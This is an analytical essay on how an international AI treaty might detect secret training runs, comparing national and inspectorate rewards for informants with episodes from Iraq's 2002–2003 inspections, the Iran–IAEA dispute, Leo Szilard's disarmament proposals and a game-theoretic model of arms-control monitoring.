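Iran's complaint against the IAEA is closer to the engineer's situation because it concerns the names of individuals. Assassins killed four Iranian scientists between 2010 and 2012 and a fifth in 2020, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments regarded as the head of Iran's past weapons work. Iran blamed Israel, and in 2012 it told the Security Council that the killers might have used information from UN bodies, including from the IAEA's interviews with scientists. Shortly before Israel attacked Iran's nuclear program in June 2025, Iranian media said that captured Israeli documents showed the agency passing scientists' names to Israel. By its own count, Israel killed more than a dozen scientists in the attack.

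The killings are established, but the leak is only alleged, and Israel had other ways to learn the names. In 2007 the Security Council published two of them, Fakhrizadeh and Fereydoon Abbasi, on a sanctions list. Abbasi died in the 2025 attack. Israeli agents also stole a large part of Iran's nuclear archive in 2018. The deaths are therefore not evidence for the accusation, though none of this disproves it.

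Iran's parliament voted on 25 June 2025 to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, and the agency's inspectors left in early July. In September the two sides agreed on a way to resume inspections, but Iran ended that agreement in November. The alleged leak probably mattered less than the bombing and the agency board's declaration, a day before the attack, that Iran had breached its obligations. Still, a country could make the same accusation against an AI inspectorate that held its researchers' names, whether or not the inspectorate had leaked anything.

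### Keeping names and secrets from governments

Staffing rules could address much of what went wrong in Iraq. When the Security Council replaced UNSCOM in 1999, it required the new commission's staff to be international civil servants, answerable to the UN rather than to their own governments. Melman had similarly wanted well-paid inspectors from many countries, with secure jobs and postings chosen partly at random. Such rules would make inspectors less dependent on their governments, although some might still report home out of loyalty. An AI inspectorate would also need to take apart and examine any monitoring equipment that a state supplied, because the American listening devices in Iraq were hidden in equipment that the inspectors used every day.

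The inspectorate could keep reporters' identities secret by separating its reward office from its inspection teams, so that inspectors did not know who had reported a site. The treaty would also have to keep the office's files from member states. The existing drafts are not well suited to this. The Model Convention gives all members access to much of what its agency learns, and its clause on keeping reports confidential until someone faces charges is in square brackets, like the one on payment. The paper version of the MIRI draft protects reporters' names but gives the United States and China everything else.

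Limited disclosure would make a leak less damaging, because the files would contain no model weights or code. They would still contain the location of the hidden data center, which inspectors need and an attacker would want. The routine visits would create another risk, because the inspectorate would have to meet many of a country's leading AI specialists to conceal the few who reported something, and its appointment records would list them all. After the assassinations of Iranian nuclear scientists, a government might refuse to let that list leave the country. It could keep the list itself and let inspectors check names at the door without writing them down, but the inspectors would then be less likely to notice when someone stopped coming.

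## Arrangements in between: national money for reports made to the inspectorate

A government that does not want a rival to pay its engineers, or an inspectorate to hold their names, could itself offer its citizens a reward for reporting its violations to the inspectorate. The physicist and disarmament campaigner Leo Szilard described such a reward in 1961. He was writing about bombs and rockets, so applying his plan to AI is an extrapolation.

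### Szilard's million dollars

Szilard's *On Disarmament* (1961), a paper for the Pugwash conference of scientists in Vermont, starts from the fact that great powers can leave a treaty. If the United States, the Soviet Union and China all wanted a disarmament treaty to last, each would have to convince the other two that it was not cheating. Szilard therefore thought the treaty did not need to specify how to inspect these three countries. Each could choose its own way of reassuring the others, provided they had discussed the possibilities before signing. He did not think foreign inspectors would be enough, because even almost unlimited numbers of them could not find bombs that the Soviet government wanted to hide.

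In the United States, the President would explain on television, on radio and in the newspapers why the government wanted to keep the treaty. He would admit that violations might occur and blame them in advance on "over-zealous subordinate governmental agencies". Citizens, particularly scientists and engineers, would have a patriotic duty to look for violations and report them to an International Control Commission. Anyone who revealed a major violation would receive $1 million (more than $10 million in today's money) from the President's Contingency Fund. The award would be free of income tax, and the recipient could emigrate with their family and take the money with them.

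Under this plan, an engineer who reported a hidden data center would be doing what her own government had asked, so its counterintelligence service could hardly call her a foreign recruit. The government could also admit that a violation had occurred without admitting that it had broken its word. That excuse might be more believable for AI than for bombs, because private companies own many of the chips and could exceed a limit without their government's knowledge. But a government that had ordered the training run itself could also publicly ask for reports, since refusing would look suspicious, so the request would prove little on its own.

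Szilard thought that Americans who kept searching and never found a bomb would soon lose interest. He also thought that if the Soviet leader gave a similar speech, people might be confused by it, because they would find it hard to believe that any agency had acted against orders. Lewis Bohn, another early advocate of reporting by citizens, wanted governments to publicize the duty to report. Rotblat quotes his proposal that a government's failure to publicize it should count as a major violation. Publicity would help people hear about the invitation, but it would not make them trust it.

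Szilard's plan would also begin only after a first period of disarmament, when countries had no military secrets left to protect. An AI treaty of the kind MIRI proposes would leave many secrets in place, including the weights of permitted models. A country that rewarded its own citizens for reporting AI violations would therefore need rules from the start limiting what they could disclose.

### What Khrushchev agreed to

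Szilard had some reason to think the Soviet government might be interested. He met its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in New York on 5 October 1960. In a 1962 speech, *Are We on the Road to War?*, Szilard recalled that the Soviets had scheduled 15 minutes but the conversation lasted two hours. According to *On Disarmament*, they discussed whether the Soviet Union would create conditions in which America could rely on Soviet citizens to report secret violations to an international commission. After more private conversations in Moscow in December 1960, Szilard was convinced that the government would seriously consider doing so. He was less sure that it could create those conditions even if it wanted to, but he thought further study would probably show that it could.

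Szilard's notes on the meeting, *Conversation with K on October 5* (1960), give weaker support. He wrote them four days afterward, and they do not mention reporting by citizens. Khrushchev read a seven-page memorandum Szilard had brought, "wholeheartedly accepted" an underlined passage and offered to sign a statement confirming it, but Szilard chose to move on to other subjects. The notes do not repeat the passage, so it is unclear whether it concerned citizens' reports. Neither document records Khrushchev agreeing to a reward.

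### The version in *The Voice of the Dolphins*

In *The Voice of the Dolphins* (Szilard, 1961), a story about how the world might disarm, Russian scientists propose the reward at an imaginary conference in Vienna in 1987. The accused government pays the informant in both the story and the Pugwash paper, but the story is more specific about when. The Russian government must deposit $1 million with the commission as soon as the commission decides that a report reveals a violation. Russia gets the money back if it proves that the information was invalid. The Pugwash paper has no deposit or refund.

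The deposit would help the engineer because her government could not withhold the money while it disputed her report. But unless the government had paid in advance, it could still refuse to make the deposit.

The Russian scientists in the story also have a plan for informants who stay in the country. These informants would report their whereabouts to the commission every six months and receive part of the award each time, so the commission would know the government had not arrested or shot them. Arresting or shooting an informant would also be a violation, and anyone who reported it would earn another $1 million. An AI inspectorate could copy this plan, although it would work best for people whose government already knew what they had done. An engineer who was still anonymous would risk exposing herself by going to the inspectorate twice a year.

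The scientists doubt that any of this would work while Russia still had mobile rockets, since Russia could not let informants reveal the rockets' locations. A memorandum at the conference suggests that governments could "inspect" informants while they were passing on information, to make sure they left those locations out. A state worried about model weights might ask for the same right, but its officials would then learn who was reporting and probably what they had reported. The arrangement Baker and colleagues propose, in which supervisors cannot see the employee's screen, would protect the engineer better.

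### Hiding bombs on purpose

To keep Americans looking, and to show other countries how well they looked, Szilard proposed what he called a game. It would work as follows:

1. The government appoints committees of three to seven people, each of which hides one bomb or rocket. Members may lie, cheat and threaten to keep it secret. Each year that it stays hidden, they receive a bonus equal to their salaries.
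2. Each committee describes where and how it hid the weapon. The government seals the description in a numbered envelope and deposits it with the commission, together with similar envelopes that contain only blank paper.
3. The President asks citizens to search for the weapons and offers a substantial reward for reporting one to the commission.
4. When someone reports a weapon, the government tells the commission which envelope describes it. If none does, the weapon is a real violation.
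5. From time to time, other countries open a random sample of perhaps 50 envelopes and see how many contain descriptions.

Because some sheets are blank, nobody can learn the number of hidden weapons by counting envelopes, but other countries can estimate it from the samples. For example, if 10 of 50 sampled envelopes contained descriptions of unreported weapons and 200 envelopes remained, about 40 weapons would still be hidden. Repeated samples, together with the reports, would show roughly how long a weapon could stay hidden.

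Szilard argued that citizens would be just as likely to find a real violation as a planted one. If planted bombs rarely stayed hidden for more than two years, a government could not expect an illegal bomb to stay hidden longer. His test would also measure whether people noticed violations and reported them, while Melman's test letters could show only that reports got through. The test might also make reporting feel less disloyal, since an engineer who found a secret site could suppose that her government had planted it as a test.

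### Twenty planted chip clusters

An AI treaty could use groups of undeclared chips instead of bombs. Suppose a state plants 20 such clusters and its citizens report 16 of them within a year. Four of the 20 have stayed hidden, so the chance of lasting a year is about 20 percent. If a similar real cluster faces the same risk of discovery in its second year, its chance of lasting two years is:

4/20 × 4/20 = 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, or 4 percent.

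Twenty clusters are too few for a precise estimate. The 95 percent confidence interval for a cluster's chance of going unreported for one year runs from about 6 to 44 percent, which gives a range of 0.3 to 19 percent for two years. With 200 planted clusters and 160 reports, the two-year range would narrow to between 2 and 7 percent. At 2025 prices, 200 clusters of 16 H100 chips each would cost about $100 million. Clusters of 800 chips, large enough to complete a prohibited training run in a month, would cost about $500 million for 20 and $5 billion for 200. The state could later use the chips for permitted work.

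The calculation also assumes that all the clusters are equally hard to find. If 16 were badly hidden and the other four were impossible to find, the first year's results would be the same, but a cluster's chance of lasting two years would be 20 percent. Citizens will generally find the easiest sites first, so 4 percent is probably too low. Leaving the last four clusters in place for another year would help to show how far off it is.

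Even an accurate 4 percent would be less reassuring for AI than for bombs. A state has to keep an illegal bomb hidden for as long as it wants to have one, but has to hide a training run only until it finishes. At the rate in the example, a cluster would have an 87 percent chance of staying hidden for its first month, which could be long enough to finish a run. The test would be more useful against a longer program that needed many training runs.

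### Would a state guard a real violation better?

A planted cluster would probably be easier to expose than a real state project. The team that hid a planted cluster would lose a bonus if it were found, whereas people who exposed a real project might go to prison. The government could also vet the real project's staff, keep them on the site and have its counterintelligence service watch them. It could not treat people who reported planted clusters the same way without discouraging everyone else from taking part. The government would also have a reason to hide the planted clusters badly, because it would want other countries to see its citizens find them quickly. The inspectorate could reduce this last problem by choosing the hiding teams and paying their bonuses.

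A planted cluster would be harder to find than a real one if fewer people worked on it. Nobody has to visit a buried bomb, but a working data center needs electricity, cooling and repairs, and a real training run also needs researchers who know what they are training. An idle cluster would have fewer witnesses, so planted clusters would have to run realistic workloads and use ordinary contractors, such as the engineer's company. Even then, Szilard's claim that real and planted violations are equally easy to find seems more plausible for a company acting without its government's knowledge than for a secret state program.

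A state could also cheat in the game by depositing an envelope that describes a real illegal cluster and, if someone reported the cluster, claiming to have planted it. To prevent this, the inspectorate could agree in advance on what planted clusters would compute and check each one after a report. To avoid warning a violator, the inspectorate would also need to visit before asking for the envelope's number. Under the MIRI draft, 16 such visits would use most of a state's 20 challenge inspections for the year, unless the treaty exempted them.

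### Foreign employees with badges

Szilard's paper also describes an arrangement closer to a national bounty. Once the United States had disarmed almost completely, it might allow other governments to employ American citizens as plainclothes inspectors. They would travel around the country looking for violations that the public had missed. The American government would not know who they were, but they would carry badges and be immune from arrest.

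He argued that a spy serves a foreign government and himself but not the United States, whereas a plainclothes inspector would serve both countries, because the United States would have chosen this way to prove it was keeping the treaty. On this view, the target state's consent matters more than who pays. An American engineer whom China paid for reports would be an inspector if the United States had agreed to the arrangement, and a spy otherwise.

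The United States might still worry that the inspectors were working to subvert it. Szilard therefore suggested that the inspectors register with the international commission, which would disclose a few randomly chosen names each year. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) could then watch them to see whether they kept to what he called their legitimate "spying". If the commission named 5 percent of the inspectors each year, each would have about a 23 percent chance of being named within five years. That might be acceptable in a country where the immunity was reliable, but elsewhere few people would want to register.

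This arrangement depends even more than the reward does on there being no secrets left. An engineer working for a foreign government could copy model weights while looking for illegal training runs, and occasional surveillance might not catch her. For AI, it would be safer to require these inspectors to report only to the inspectorate, under the rules on limited disclosure, even though a foreign government paid their salaries.

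### American rewards for war crimes cases

The United States already pays for information that helps international courts. Through the War Crimes Rewards Program, also called the Global Criminal Justice Rewards Program, the State Department names foreigners accused of genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity and pays up to $5 million for a tip that helps get one of them arrested, handed over or convicted. In VOA's *Global Criminal Justice Rewards Program*, Ambassador Beth Van Schaack said that the program had spent about $8 million on rewards and assisted in 25 cases before international tribunals. That is about $320,000 per case, far below the maximum. Her figures show that one country's money can support international justice, but not how many suspects would have escaped without it.

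The program originally served only tribunals with an international element. Religion Clause's *State Department Gets Broader Authority* (2022) reports that Congress extended it in December 2022 to suspects whom any country arrests or convicts. The Secretary of State has "sole discretion" over most rewards under the U.S. Code's section on the *Department of State rewards program* (2023). The Secretary must explain the reasons for a reward for a particular suspect to Congress, in secret if necessary, at least 15 days before offering it publicly, according to PocketLaw's copy of the section. American and foreign officials cannot collect rewards for information they provide as part of their official duties, according to Causes's summary of the 2022 bill. The same rule in an AI reward program could exclude intelligence officers while still paying an engineer at a state laboratory who came forward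 on her own.

Catching a fugitive is easier than exposing a secret AI program. A prosecutor has usually named the suspect already, and an arrest shows that the information was good. The engineer would have to reveal a violation that nobody had alleged, and the United States could not confirm it without access to the site. A government may be willing to give up a fugitive, particularly one who served a previous regime or fled from another country. It would be much less willing to give up an AI program it ran for its own security, and it could use its police and courts to pursue whoever reported it.

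The program also covers only foreigners, and the United States chooses which of them to name. An AI reward on the same model would pay for evidence against China but not against the United States, so China would have good reason to treat it as a national bounty even if every report went to the inspectorate. The United States could make the offer fairer by giving the money to the inspectorate in advance, letting it decide whom to pay, and including American violations. China might still object to a reward its rival had funded. If China contributed an equal share, the arrangement would in effect be an inspectorate reward.

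## Iraq, 2002 to 2003: national offers to scientists alongside UN inspections

In 2002 and 2003, the United States tried to win over scientists from Iraq's weapons programs while UN inspectors were asking to interview them. The American offer resembled a national bounty, but it mainly promised resettlement, and only Iraqi officials mentioned cash. The episode applies only partly to an AI treaty, because it concerned chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and Iraq was under threat of invasion throughout.

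### Reported approaches in May 2002

UN weapons inspectors had been out of Iraq for more than three years when an Iraqi delegation arrived in New York on 1 May 2002 to discuss their return. According to Gulf News' *Scientist defection plans pose difficulties*, Jaafar Dhia Jaafar, the physicist widely regarded as the father of Iraq's nuclear weapons program, joined the delegation a day late, after officials at the American embassy in Jordan had questioned him for several hours before giving him a visa. Iraqi diplomats told the UN that the Americans had also offered him and other officials money to defect. General Amer al-Saadi, a senior adviser to Saddam Hussein, was reportedly another target. An Arabic newspaper in London, citing Iraqi officials, reported that American agents had phoned delegates at their hotels and tried to tempt them with a case full of cash.

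These claims came from Iraqi officials, who wanted the United States to look disruptive, and the CIA declined to comment. But Iraq complained at the time, months before scientists' defections became a public issue, and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan took the complaint seriously enough to move the next talks to Vienna. The United States had also persuaded two diplomats at Iraq's UN mission to defect the previous summer. It is therefore plausible that American officials approached the delegates, even if the claim about a case of cash is false.

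The approaches failed, and in Jaafar's case the inspectors had already learned a good deal without paying. Hans Blix, who ran the IAEA when it investigated Iraq's nuclear program after the 1991 war, told Arms Control Today in the interview *Verifying Arms Control Agreements* that the big revelations had come from discussions with Jaafar. The IAEA was still talking to Jaafar in 2003. Robert Kelley, one of its senior inspectors, recalls in SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors* that he was preparing to meet Jaafar on the day he was told to leave Baghdad.

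### Resolution 1441 and the American promise

The UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441 on 8 November 2002, giving strong powers to the IAEA and the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). UNMOVIC, which Blix now led, covered chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Its *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) explains that paragraph 5 allowed inspectors to interview Iraqi officials and others inside or outside the country, and to decide for themselves whether an Iraqi observer would be present. They could also take interviewees' families abroad. Paragraph 7 entitled them to the names of everyone who had worked on the weapons programs.

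The Council wanted to correct a problem from the 1990s, when Iraqi officials sat in on interviews and interrupted them. In *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations*, Blix (2003) called interviews under Saddam Hussein "somewhat problematic" because people knew what the regime wanted them to say.

The inspectors could take scientists out of Iraq but had no country in which to settle them. The United States could offer resettlement, although it had at first encouraged its European allies to take the lead. On 10 January 2003, American officials said they had promised the UN to permanently resettle scientists who provided information on Iraq's secret arms programs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Vows to Give Asylum to Key Iraqis*. Some relatives could come too. The United States had also given the inspectors a list of 80 to 100 key scientists,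 out of an estimated 18,000 people who had worked on the programs. It was pressing Blix to invite about two dozen of the scientists to Cyprus as early as the following week.

Existing law allowed the United States to admit only a hundred defectors a year. In the fall of 2002, a bipartisan group of senators introduced a bill to admit as many as 500 Iraqi scientists with their families, but it died for procedural reasons at the end of the session. They revived it as the Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003. Agres reports in *US hopes to lure Iraqi scientists* that the Senate passed it unanimously on 20 March, one day after the war began.

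The bill would have given permanent residence to scientists who shared information with the US government, without requiring them to speak to the UN. Senator Joseph Biden, who supported it, praised people with "the courage to betray" Saddam's programs. The bill came too late to help the inspectors, who had left Iraq two days before the vote. In October 2003, *Iraq* (Squassoni, 2003), a Congressional Research Service report, still described it as legislation that "would provide visas". The delay probably made little difference, since an official had told the Los Angeles Times in January that the government had other legal ways to give scientists permanent residence.

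### Blix and the "defection agency"

American pressure on the inspectors began before the promise of resettlement. According to Nadis's *Spiriting away scientists*, some officials wanted the inspectors to remove scientists from Iraq by force if they would not leave voluntarily. At a press conference in early December 2002, Blix replied that his team would not abduct anybody and was not "serving as a defection agency". He welcomed recommendations from governments but said the inspectors were "in nobody's pocket".

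Blix also had practical objections. His *Notes for briefing the Security Council regarding inspections in Iraq* (2002) called interviews abroad an option but said that nobody could be taken abroad without consent and that the arrangements needed careful examination. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that he was worried about extended families, because a scientist might be able to bring his wife and children to Cyprus, but his parents, brothers and cousins would still be in Iraq.

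Blix wanted governments to deal with defectors and pass on what they learned, while the inspectors stayed out of recruitment. On 14 February 2003, he told the Security Council that inspections in a society as closed as Iraq's required help from defectors and intelligence agencies. By the end of that month, about a dozen governments had given UNMOVIC information. One tip had led inspectors to a private home containing some 3,000 pages of documents, many of them about enriching uranium with lasers.

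After UNSCOM was used for spying, the UN adopted rules that supported this separation by requiring governments to send their intelligence to UNMOVIC through one senior official. Squassoni reports the objection that intelligence agencies would share less if they received less in return.

Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's former deputy head, wanted such offers tied more closely to inspections. He argued that the UN should offer safe haven to people who needed it to tell the truth, and that UNSCOM could have accounted for Iraq's weapons quickly if it could have handed out 100 green cards (US permanent residence permits). His argument is most persuasive for the early 1990s, when Iraq was still hiding a biological weapons program. Getting green cards through UNSCOM would have spared scientists from dealing with the CIA, but Iraq could easily have portrayed an inspector carrying them as an American recruiter.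 Permits from several neutral countries would have been easier to defend.

### How Iraq responded

Iraq nominally cooperated. By the end of December it had agreed to let scientists leave the country if they chose to, and on 28 December it gave the inspectors more than 500 names. Blix considered the list inadequate. It included about 400 people from the programs that UNMOVIC covered, whereas UNSCOM had known of more than 3,500.

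Iraqi officials had some reason to be wary of the request. Blix had addressed it to General al-Saadi (IAEA press statement, 2002), one of the men whom the Americans had reportedly tried to recruit in May. Al-Saadi could reasonably have wondered whether the names would reach Washington. Some Iraqi comments called the inspectors' work a spy operation. Blix told the Council on 9 January that the names would help show whether former weapons staff had moved to peaceful jobs, which would support Iraq's own account.

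Nine days later, Faleh Hassan Hamza, a scientist who directed a factory that developed lasers for the military, told reporters in Baghdad that an American inspector had suggested he leave Iraq by accompanying his wife abroad for diabetes treatment. According to his account, published in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the inspector spoke to him after a search of his house, while the Iraqi official accompanying them was out of the room for three minutes, and asked if he was "seeking an alternative." He said he had refused, and compared the inspectors' methods to those of the mafia.

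Nobody else heard the conversation, and Hamza could hardly have praised the offer in front of reporters. The inspectors had just taken thousands of documents from his house, so he had reason to show his loyalty. But the story was believable because Resolution 1441 allowed the inspectors to take him and his wife abroad, and the inspector's own government had promised homes to scientists who talked. Even a proper invitation to an interview could have sounded to him like American recruitment.

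### Fourteen private interviews

UNMOVIC's requests for private interviews produced little at first. On 27 January, Blix told the Council that all 11 people it had asked would speak only with an Iraqi official present or at the offices of Iraq's monitoring directorate. One man came to a Baghdad hotel that week with an official and insisted on having a witness, according to a press statement from the IAEA (2003). Others wanted to record the conversation. The figures rose over the next seven weeks:

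| Date in 2003 | Requests by UNMOVIC | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 11 people | No private interviews |
| 28 February | 28 people | Three had accepted after first refusing |
| 7 March | 38 people | Ten had accepted, seven of them in the past week |
| 18 March, when inspectors left | 54 interviews | 14 held |

The final figures come from the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. A correction from the IAEA (2003) in late January counted 16 requests to 13 people, so the final figures may also include repeated requests to the same people. About a quarter of the requests succeeded, whether or not repeats are counted. The IAEA did somewhat better. It held more than nine private interviews in February alone, mostly with specialists in centrifuges for enriching uranium, although some interviewees brought tape recorders.

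Blix suggested that interviewees wanted an official in the room so they could prove they had said nothing forbidden. A private interview protected them from interruption but left them without a witness. The inspectors did not always keep interviewees' identities private. Their statement of 28 December named a metallurgist they had interviewed the day before, to explain that he had not worked on the nuclear program.

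The timing of the acceptances suggests that the Iraqi government influenced scientists more than the American offer did. Iraq promised on 20 January to encourage private interviews. Three people who had refused interviews agreed to them just before Blix arrived for talks on 8 February, and nobody else accepted for almost three weeks. The next seven accepted in the week before his March briefing, as war approached. No response was visible in the two weeks after newspapers reported the promise of resettlement, though some scientists may not have heard of it, and others may have been interested but afraid to say so.

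The interviews were still useful. Blix described the first three as informative, and UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews* reports that one senior scientist talked for about four hours. But the inspectors ran out of time. Iraq had named many people who it said took part in destroying its chemical and biological weapons in 1991, and *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (Blix, 2003) says that UNMOVIC had interviewed only a handful of them.

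Neither UNMOVIC nor the IAEA interviewed anyone outside Iraq. On 7 March Blix said he would request such interviews shortly, but the inspectors left eleven days later. Squassoni found that no one from Iraq's weapons community was known to have defected during the inspections.

### What the offers cost the inspectors

The American efforts appear to have made the inspectors look less neutral. The United States supplied a list of people to interview, promised them homes and publicly urged Blix to fly them to Cyprus. Blix had to keep explaining that he did not work for Washington, and on 27 January he complained of "farfetched allegations" that his inspectors' questions served intelligence purposes.

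But Iraq would probably have made such allegations anyway. It had called inspectors spies in the 1990s, with some justification. It had another reason for suspicion in 2002 because, according to Kelley in SIPRI's account, a very large share of the new inspectors came from the American military and nuclear weapons laboratories. Although they were UN employees while they served, their previous employers were no secret.

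The offers did not stop the inspections either. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, and Iraq almost always let the inspectors in promptly. If the offers did harm, it was probably in the interviews, where scientists had to decide whether talking privately would make them look like defectors. The size of that effect cannot be measured, because scientists had other reasons to refuse private interviews.

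### War, fear and the missing weapons

Fear of reprisal was the most obvious of those reasons. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programs, had defected in 1995. Iraq lured him back and killed him. A scientist with less powerful relatives could not expect better treatment, and a home in the United States would not protect the people he left behind. The small number of acceptances is therefore weak evidence of how an engineer at an AI company in a freer country would respond to a reward, though it is more relevant to a country whose government punishes families.

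The threat of invasion pushed Iraq the other way, toward cooperation. Blix thought strong outside pressure might explain why Iraq opened its sites so readily, and Iraqi officials became more active as war approached. A government that did not fear invasion might have responded to American recruitment by expelling the inspectors. Iraq's willingness to let them stay is therefore weak evidence that national offers and international inspections can coexist.

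The scientists also had no hidden arsenal to reveal. UNMOVIC found no evidence that Iraq had continued or restarted its programs for weapons of mass destruction, and the American-led search after the invasion found no such weapons. Iraq had missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but it had declared them itself. A scientist who told the truth in Cyprus would usually have said that the programs had ended years earlier. The lack of revelations partly reflected the facts, so it does not show that resettlement was too small a reward.

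American officials may not have believed such a scientist. Kelley recalls that President Bush described the interviewees as coached intelligence officers, while officials in Washington accepted stories from defectors such as the informant Curveball. The United States had promised a home to people who provided information about secret programs. A scientist who said that none remained had less to offer, although his evidence might have helped to prevent a war. Iraq had kept poor records of destroying its weapons in 1991, and credible witnesses could have supported its claim that they were gone.

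An AI inspectorate would face a similar problem, because most engineers it interviewed would know of no violation. If it rewarded only accusations, it would give people no reason to provide evidence that a state was complying. It could instead pay everyone it interviewed the same small fee, whatever they said, and reserve large rewards for reports of confirmed violations.

### What applies to a treaty between equals

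If a government recruits the same people whom inspectors want to interview, the target state can treat every interview as recruitment, and the inspectors will struggle to prove otherwise. This lesson holds whether or not Iraq had weapons. Staff rules helped UNMOVIC, but they could not stop the United States from announcing its own offer. An AI treaty would need to restrict its members too, for example by forbidding them to make offers to people on the inspectorate's interview list. Under Blix's arrangement, a government could still pass on information from someone who approached it unprompted.

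The inspectors took no scientists abroad for interviews, although by January 2003 the Security Council had authorized them to do so, Iraq had said that scientists could go, and the United States had promised to resettle them. The inspectors still had no settled procedure for choosing people, deciding which relatives could come, or getting them out. If an AI treaty promised asylum, the inspectorate would need to make these arrangements with host countries before anyone asked for help. Otherwise a training run could finish while officials were still deciding which of an engineer's relatives could come.

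The interviews in Baghdad also suggest that a government can influence whether scientists consent to be interviewed. Iraq agreed to private interviews on 20 January, but its scientists mostly kept refusing until the government seemed to want them to accept. The routine visits that Baker and colleagues propose for AI staff would reduce this problem but not remove it, because a government could still tell everyone what to say.

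The case cannot show whether offering resettlement would bring in good information, because the inspectors never tried it. The American promise was public for less than ten weeks, and no scientist traveled to Cyprus to test it.

The powers in Resolution 1441 would not carry over to an AI treaty either. The Security Council imposed them on a country that had lost a war in 1991 and was facing another. It could not impose them on the United States or China, so each would have to agree to open its own AI companies to the same interviews. In Iraq, the offers went only one way, with the United States offering Iraqi scientists homes in America. Under an AI treaty, China could make the same offer to engineers in California. The United States might respond as it did in June 2002, when it expelled an Iraqi diplomat it accused of recruiting Americans as spies.

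## Whether a national bounty would push a rival toward secrecy and faster development

A national bounty could weaken the treaty if a rival government discovered the payments to its AI engineers and treated them as spy recruitment. That government might tighten secrecy so much that the inspectorate also learned less, and it might speed up its own AI program in case the treaty collapsed.

There is good evidence that China would treat an American bounty as an attempt to recruit spies. The evidence that it would become more secretive is indirect, and the claim that it would develop AI faster is conjecture. No government is known to have offered a reward for evidence of AI treaty violations, so the evidence comes from ordinary espionage and earlier arms control.

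### How China has answered American appeals

On 1 May 2025 the CIA posted two Chinese-language videos asking Chinese officials to become informants. China's foreign ministry promised measures against "infiltration and sabotage activities", according to Reuters' *China, in response to CIA videos, warns of measures against ‘infiltration, sabotage’*. In February 2026 the CIA released another video, asking military officers for information about China's leaders and armed forces. The ministry used almost the same words the next day, according to The Standard's *Beijing vows measures after CIA Chinese language recruitment ad*.

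These appeals were not about AI, but in September 2026 CIA Deputy Director Michael Ellis said publicly that the United States was spying on China more broadly, and that information held by Chinese companies in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology could count as intelligence. China Military's *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026), a commentary from the state-run Global Times, notes that *The New York Times* called such openness rare. Three days after Ellis spoke, China's Commerce Ministry demanded that the spying stop and threatened to punish offenders under the Counter-Espionage Law, according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026).

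Governments routinely protest about spying, so the statements are weak evidence of how alarmed Chinese leaders were. They do show which law an engineer could be prosecuted under if she answered an American offer.

A bounty would pay only for evidence that a state had broken a treaty, whereas the CIA was asking for secrets of any kind. But Chinese security officials warn people about offers that begin with modest requests. In a case that the Ministry of State Security publicized in August 2026, a foreign diplomat paid an employee of an arms-trading company a few hundred dollars to translate several pages of technical material. *军工企业骨干遭围猎 为两国境外间谍提供敏感资料 细节披露* (王, 2026) reports that the diplomat then asked what equipment the company imported, and eventually paid him tens of thousands of dollars. Xinhua's *落入间谍陷阱的他，“自救”成功* (2026) describes a postdoctoral researcher whose paid academic consulting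 abroad led to questions about secret projects. An engineer who saw a reward for the address of a data center might expect more sensitive requests to follow. She might also think it safer to report the offer, since the researcher came forward himself and the ministry did not prosecute him.

Beijing would also doubt an American promise to buy no other information. The Commerce Ministry's full statement on Ellis's remarks, published by Xinhua as *商务部新闻发言人就美国中情局高官公开表示对中国开展间谍活动答记者问* (2026), accused the United States of ignoring a presidential directive of 2014 and an executive order of 2022. Both bar American agencies from collecting foreign trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage. The accusation is weaker than it sounds, because both documents concern signals intelligence rather than human sources and allow agencies to collect commercial information for national security.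 But a bounty's limits would probably contain a similar exception, and China would expect the United States to use it.

### How monitoring can defeat a treaty

China's view of the offer could affect whether a treaty is possible at all, not just the tone of diplomacy. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains how, though it studies weapons rather than AI. In its model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it and rewards it for complying, for example by making concessions in other disputes. The watching state withdraws the reward if it detects cheating.

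An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds within a given period with probability λ. If it fails, the other state still detects it with probability τ. The first state can be trusted to comply only if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the largest reward the watching state can offer, G is what the cheater would gain by arming successfully instead of being punished, and δ discounts future gains. The left side is the cheater's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

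Suppose S is 10, G is 50, k is 1 and δ is effectively 1. If an attempt has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in each period, the condition becomes 1 + 9τ ≥ 4, so the watching state needs at least a 33 percent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success doubles to 20 percent, the condition becomes 2 + 8τ ≥ 9, and the state needs about an 88 percent chance of detection. An AI treaty would probably be more like the second case, because a violator could finish a prohibited training run in about a month.

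Spying can sometimes provide enough detection without inspections. Coe and Vaynman point to the naval treaties between the world wars, which limited large warships that governments could count through espionage. By the same logic, a national bounty could make a treaty possible. If satellites and existing spies gave a 25 percent chance of detection in the easier case above, a bounty that raised it to 35 percent would be enough to do so. This is the best argument that fear of exposure would deter cheating. But AI chips are much easier to hide than battleships, and they look the same whether they are doing permitted or prohibited work.

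Where spying is not enough to detect cheating, the monitored state has to let inspectors in. They may see things that have nothing to do with the treaty, such as weaknesses in the state's defenses, and some may be spies who recruit sources. The state will refuse inspections if its rival could learn so much that the rival would rather attack or build up its forces than keep the treaty. A treaty therefore needs enough openness to expose cheating but not so much that it gives the rival this advantage, and sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions.

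Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in several negotiations. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s partly because it feared that the United States would use them to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Britain resisted inspections between the wars because they could have revealed how weak its forces were. In the 1980s, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of their intermediate-range missiles after coming to think that these would expose little else.

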